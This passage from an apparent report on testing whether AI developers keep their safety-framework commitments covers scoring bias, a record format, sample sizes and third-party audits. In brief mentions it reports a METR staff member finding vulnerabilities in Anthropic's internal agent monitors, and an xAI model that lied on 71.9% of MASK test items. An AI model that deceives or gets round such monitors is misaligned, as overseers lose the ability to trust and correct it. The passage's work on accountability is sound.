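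Requiring proof of compliance, as Wang and colleagues did, distorts the results in a different way. Suppose companies keep 80% of their specific promises and 60% of their vague ones, and publish proof for 80% of the specific promises they keep but only 20% of the vague ones. The specific promises would then score 64% and the vague ones 12%. Specific promises would correctly score higher, but the measured gap would be 52 percentage points instead of 20. The same conduct can therefore make specific promises look worse than vague ones or far better, depending on how the scorer treats missing evidence.

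### Promises that are hard to fail

Vague promises can also score well because the scorer has to invent a standard for them. In one sentence of the 2023 text, companies promised to advance AI safety research and to empower their trust and safety teams. Twelve of the 16 companies got the point for research, but only two got the one for teams. Wang and colleagues gave the point for teams only if a company identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Neither scoring standard is in the promise, so the gap may reflect the scorers' rules as much as the companies' conduct.

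Counting a conditional commitment as kept before its trigger occurs inflates the compliance score. The company usually decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and it may have a strong reason to decide that it hasn't. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

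Gallagher also describes two cases in which the Midas Project has challenged developers other than OpenAI:

- xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding.
- Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said its evaluations of the older model covered the update, and later added that it had run further safety evaluations.

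xAI's promise was more precise than Google's, which made it easier for outsiders to accuse xAI of breaking it, as in the detection example. They could compare two numbers, whereas with Google they first had to argue about what counted as a material increase and which model was running. xAI could still dispute which models the limit covered.

Developers drop some commitments before anyone can break them. Zhu traced about 536 commitments from one version of a framework to the next, counting a commitment again each time it passed through a revision. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 43%. The share ranged from 2% in two of xAI's revisions to 81% in Anthropic's move to version 3. If 43% were typical, only about a third of commitments would go through two revisions without one of these changes. A study that looked only at the current text would miss the original form of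 the others.

Finally, a company can be scored as keeping a promise that doesn't apply to it. In the White House study, companies without audio or image models received points for marking AI-generated content, and these made up one in eight of all the points.

### What a fair test would record

Researchers could avoid much of this by keeping one record for each commitment in each version of a document. The version matters even for the White House list, because the July 2023 and September texts cover different models. A company that released a model weaker than GPT-4 but stronger than its own earlier models could be committed to publishing a report under the September text, though not under the July one. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, regardless of which text it had signed.

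A record for one of the Seoul signatories might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Mistral AI |
| Commitment and version | Publish a safety framework (Seoul text, May 2024) |
| Specificity | Settles the actor, act, date and evidence |
| Did the company already do this? | No |
| Has the duty come due? | Yes, in February 2025 |
| Outcome | Broken |
| Basis for the outcome | Public searches found no framework |

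The fourth field helps separate selection from the effect of the promise. Three signatories already had frameworks, so their compliance is weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

Even a record this simple depends on what counts as a framework. Zhu lists six companies without one, and so do Stelling and colleagues, but only four companies appear on both lists. Stelling and colleagues omit IBM and Samsung and include 01.AI and Minimax, which weren't among the original 16 signatories.

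Zhu's public collection of framework versions holds much of the raw material for a test, including a digital fingerprint of each file. Researchers would need to add specificity ratings and compliance outcomes. They would also need to save new documents as they appear, because companies sometimes take old ones down. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check them against the old text.

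The easiest way to keep hindsight out of the specificity ratings is to rate promises and publish the ratings before the deadlines pass. The White House accord, with deadlines in December and January, is an early chance to try this.

Zhu's method is a useful starting point for a compliance test. After a first pass through the text, Zhu settled six ambiguities in the coding rules and then froze the rules. New copies of the AI model later re-coded 249 disputed rows without seeing the earlier codes, and in 83% of those rows they agreed with Zhu on how the commitment had changed. But a compliance test would need at least two human coders, because deciding that a company broke a commitment is a more serious judgement than deciding that a sentence changed.

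### Five outcomes

Once a duty has come due, each record would get one of five outcomes:

- **Kept:** evidence shows that the company did what the text required.
- **Broken:** evidence shows that it didn't.
- **Rewritten:** the company weakened or removed the promise before anyone established a breach.
- **Disputed:** the wording or the facts support more than one verdict.
- **Unverifiable:** nobody outside the company can tell.

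A commitment that never came due, or that doesn't apply to the company, would get no outcome. If people disagree about whether a commitment has come due, as OpenAI and the Midas Project do over GPT-5.3-Codex, its outcome should be "disputed".

For vague promises, coders would have to write down in advance what would count as a breach. If they can't think of any conduct that would break the promise, they should code the outcome as "unverifiable" instead of "kept". Otherwise, a vague promise could count as kept just because nothing could break it.

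Researchers should also report how much the unverifiable cases could change the answer. In the White House study, the average of 53% would rise to 100% if companies had kept every promise for which Wang and colleagues found too little evidence. That range is too wide to show whether companies keep specific promises more often than vague ones.

### Comparing each company with itself

The fairest comparison is between a company's specific promises and its own vague ones, because differences between companies in size, culture and how much they publish then largely cancel out. If Anthropic publishes more than Cohere about everything, for example, that affects both kinds of promise.

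This doesn't remove selection within a company, which might be more specific about promises that are easier to keep. Publishing a report on schedule, for example, is easier than preventing a model from helping to make a weapon. Researchers could compare promises on the same subject, such as model testing, and control for whether the company was already doing what it promised. They could also look for cases, which may be rare, where a company made an existing promise more precise without changing what it required, and check whether the company's conduct improved afterwards.

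The age of a commitment also matters, because one that has been in force for three years has had more chances to fail than one published last month. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, can account for this. Each commitment would enter the analysis when it took effect and leave when the company broke or loosened it, or when the study ended.

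Loosening has to count as a competing outcome, meaning one that prevents researchers from ever seeing the outcome they are interested in. Ignoring it can produce a misleading result. Suppose that over two years companies treat 100 specific and 100 vague promises as follows:

| Outcome | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 10 | 10 |
| Loosened first | 40 | 5 |
| Kept | 50 | 85 |

If researchers dropped the loosened promises, companies would appear to have broken 17% of the specific ones (10 of 60) and 11% of the vague ones (10 of 95). Counting all 100 of each kind gives a breach rate of 10% for both, but companies loosened 40 specific promises and only 5 vague ones. If companies loosened promises because they were about to break them, the underlying breach rate for specific promises would be higher than either 10% or 17%. For example, if half the loosened promises would have been broken,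 the rates would be 30% for specific promises and 12.5% for vague ones. Researchers should therefore report breaches and loosening side by side, instead of assuming that loosened promises would have been broken at the same rate as the others.

### How many commitments would it take?

Suppose companies really keep 70% of their specific promises and 50% of their vague ones. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

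n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between compliance rates of 70% and 50% would take about 90 specific and 90 vague promises. The calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)². The value 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large if it exists.

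The formula assumes that promises are independent, but promises from the same company aren't, because a careless company will tend to break several. The intra-company correlation measures this as the share of variation in compliance that comes from differences between companies. If it is 0.2 and each company supplies 15 promises, the sample must be 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.8 times as large, or about 340 promises in each group.

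At 15 promises per company, the test would need about 23 companies with specific promises and another 23 with vague ones, but only twelve developers have published frameworks. Comparing each company's specific promises with its own vague ones is more realistic, because it largely removes the effect of differences between companies.

| Design | Promises needed in each group |
|---|---|
| All promises independent | About 90 |
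| Specific and vague promises from different companies, 15 from each | About 340 |
| Every company supplies equal numbers of both kinds | About 72 |
| The same, but half of the outcomes are unverifiable | About 145 |

If each company made six specific and six vague promises, twelve companies could supply 72 of each kind. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that specific promises have the same advantage at every company. Researchers would need a larger sample if the advantage varied, or to detect a smaller difference. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% compliance takes about 385 independent promises in each group.

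The frameworks contain enough commitments to test whether specificity predicts compliance, since the versions Zhu traced had between 17 and 73 each. Far fewer commitments have outcomes that can be verified, because most promises about testing, security and internal decisions concern things that happen inside the company, and many of the conditional ones may never be triggered.

### What auditors could add

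Auditors with inside access could fill many of these gaps. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe reviews where an outside party checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Reviewers could look at organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews, and monitoring systems and code. When Homewood and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews.

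Auditors could also help correct the public record by examining a random sample of a company's specific and vague promises and comparing the breaches they found with those outsiders had already caught. In the invented example, they would learn that outsiders catch 80% of breaches of specific promises and 20% of breaches of vague ones. Dividing the recorded breach rates by those shares gives true rates of 20% for specific promises (16% ÷ 0.8) and 40% for vague ones (8% ÷ 0.2). Auditors would have to choose the sample themselves, because a company could steer them towards promises it had kept.

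Some outsiders have already had this kind of access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two trials in which evaluators worked with access closer to that of employees:

- In March 2026, one staff member of the testing nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The test found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about.
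- In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face hack at OpenAI, working on site for six days. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Neither trial audited a whole framework. Since then, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators. Amodei described them as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and that companies be allowed to redact only sensitive information.

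Laws may produce more data. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section that requires a published framework. The auditors that companies are to hire under the White House accord could add more.

Better access doesn't make vague promises easier to judge. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review can become a box-ticking exercise if the commitments are loose enough to allow a wide range of conduct. One of their examples is a sentence in Anthropic's policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. The company complies whether or not it seeks that input, so an auditor could read every email at the company and still find no breach. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning a framework into a list of specific controls and checking whether the company has implemented each one.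 For research, auditors would need to write that list before they look at the company's conduct.

Gallagher similarly argues that the separate framework Anthropic published to comply with SB 53, just before the law took effect, is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. An auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant, because the framework is easy to follow. Gallagher writes from an advocacy group's perspective, but Stelling and colleagues also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive and scored it instead of the compliance framework. If legal risk pushes companies towards looser wording, audited compliance could rise while the promises become weaker.

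Audit findings also differ in how far researchers can trust them. An auditor who wants to keep a large client may be too generous, and employees may hold back information for fear of retaliation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies more on what the company says than the higher levels do. Auditors can rule out significant deception only at the highest level, which isn't feasible yet. A compliance dataset should therefore record the level of assurance behind each outcome, so that researchers can check whether any link between specificity and compliance holds when they use only the strongest evidence.

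Audits might also change the conduct they measure. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. If only some developers have auditors, researchers should compare promises within the audited group before drawing conclusions about the rest.

The remaining obstacle is that detailed review results may not be published. Homewood and colleagues suggest minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of their reviews. In the minimal version, a company discloses only that a review took place. Even in the comprehensive version, the public sees only a summary, while the detailed results go privately to selected groups. A summary such as "largely complied" wouldn't show which commitments the company had kept. Researchers would need confidential access to the detailed findings, or auditors would have to publish a verdict on each commitment.
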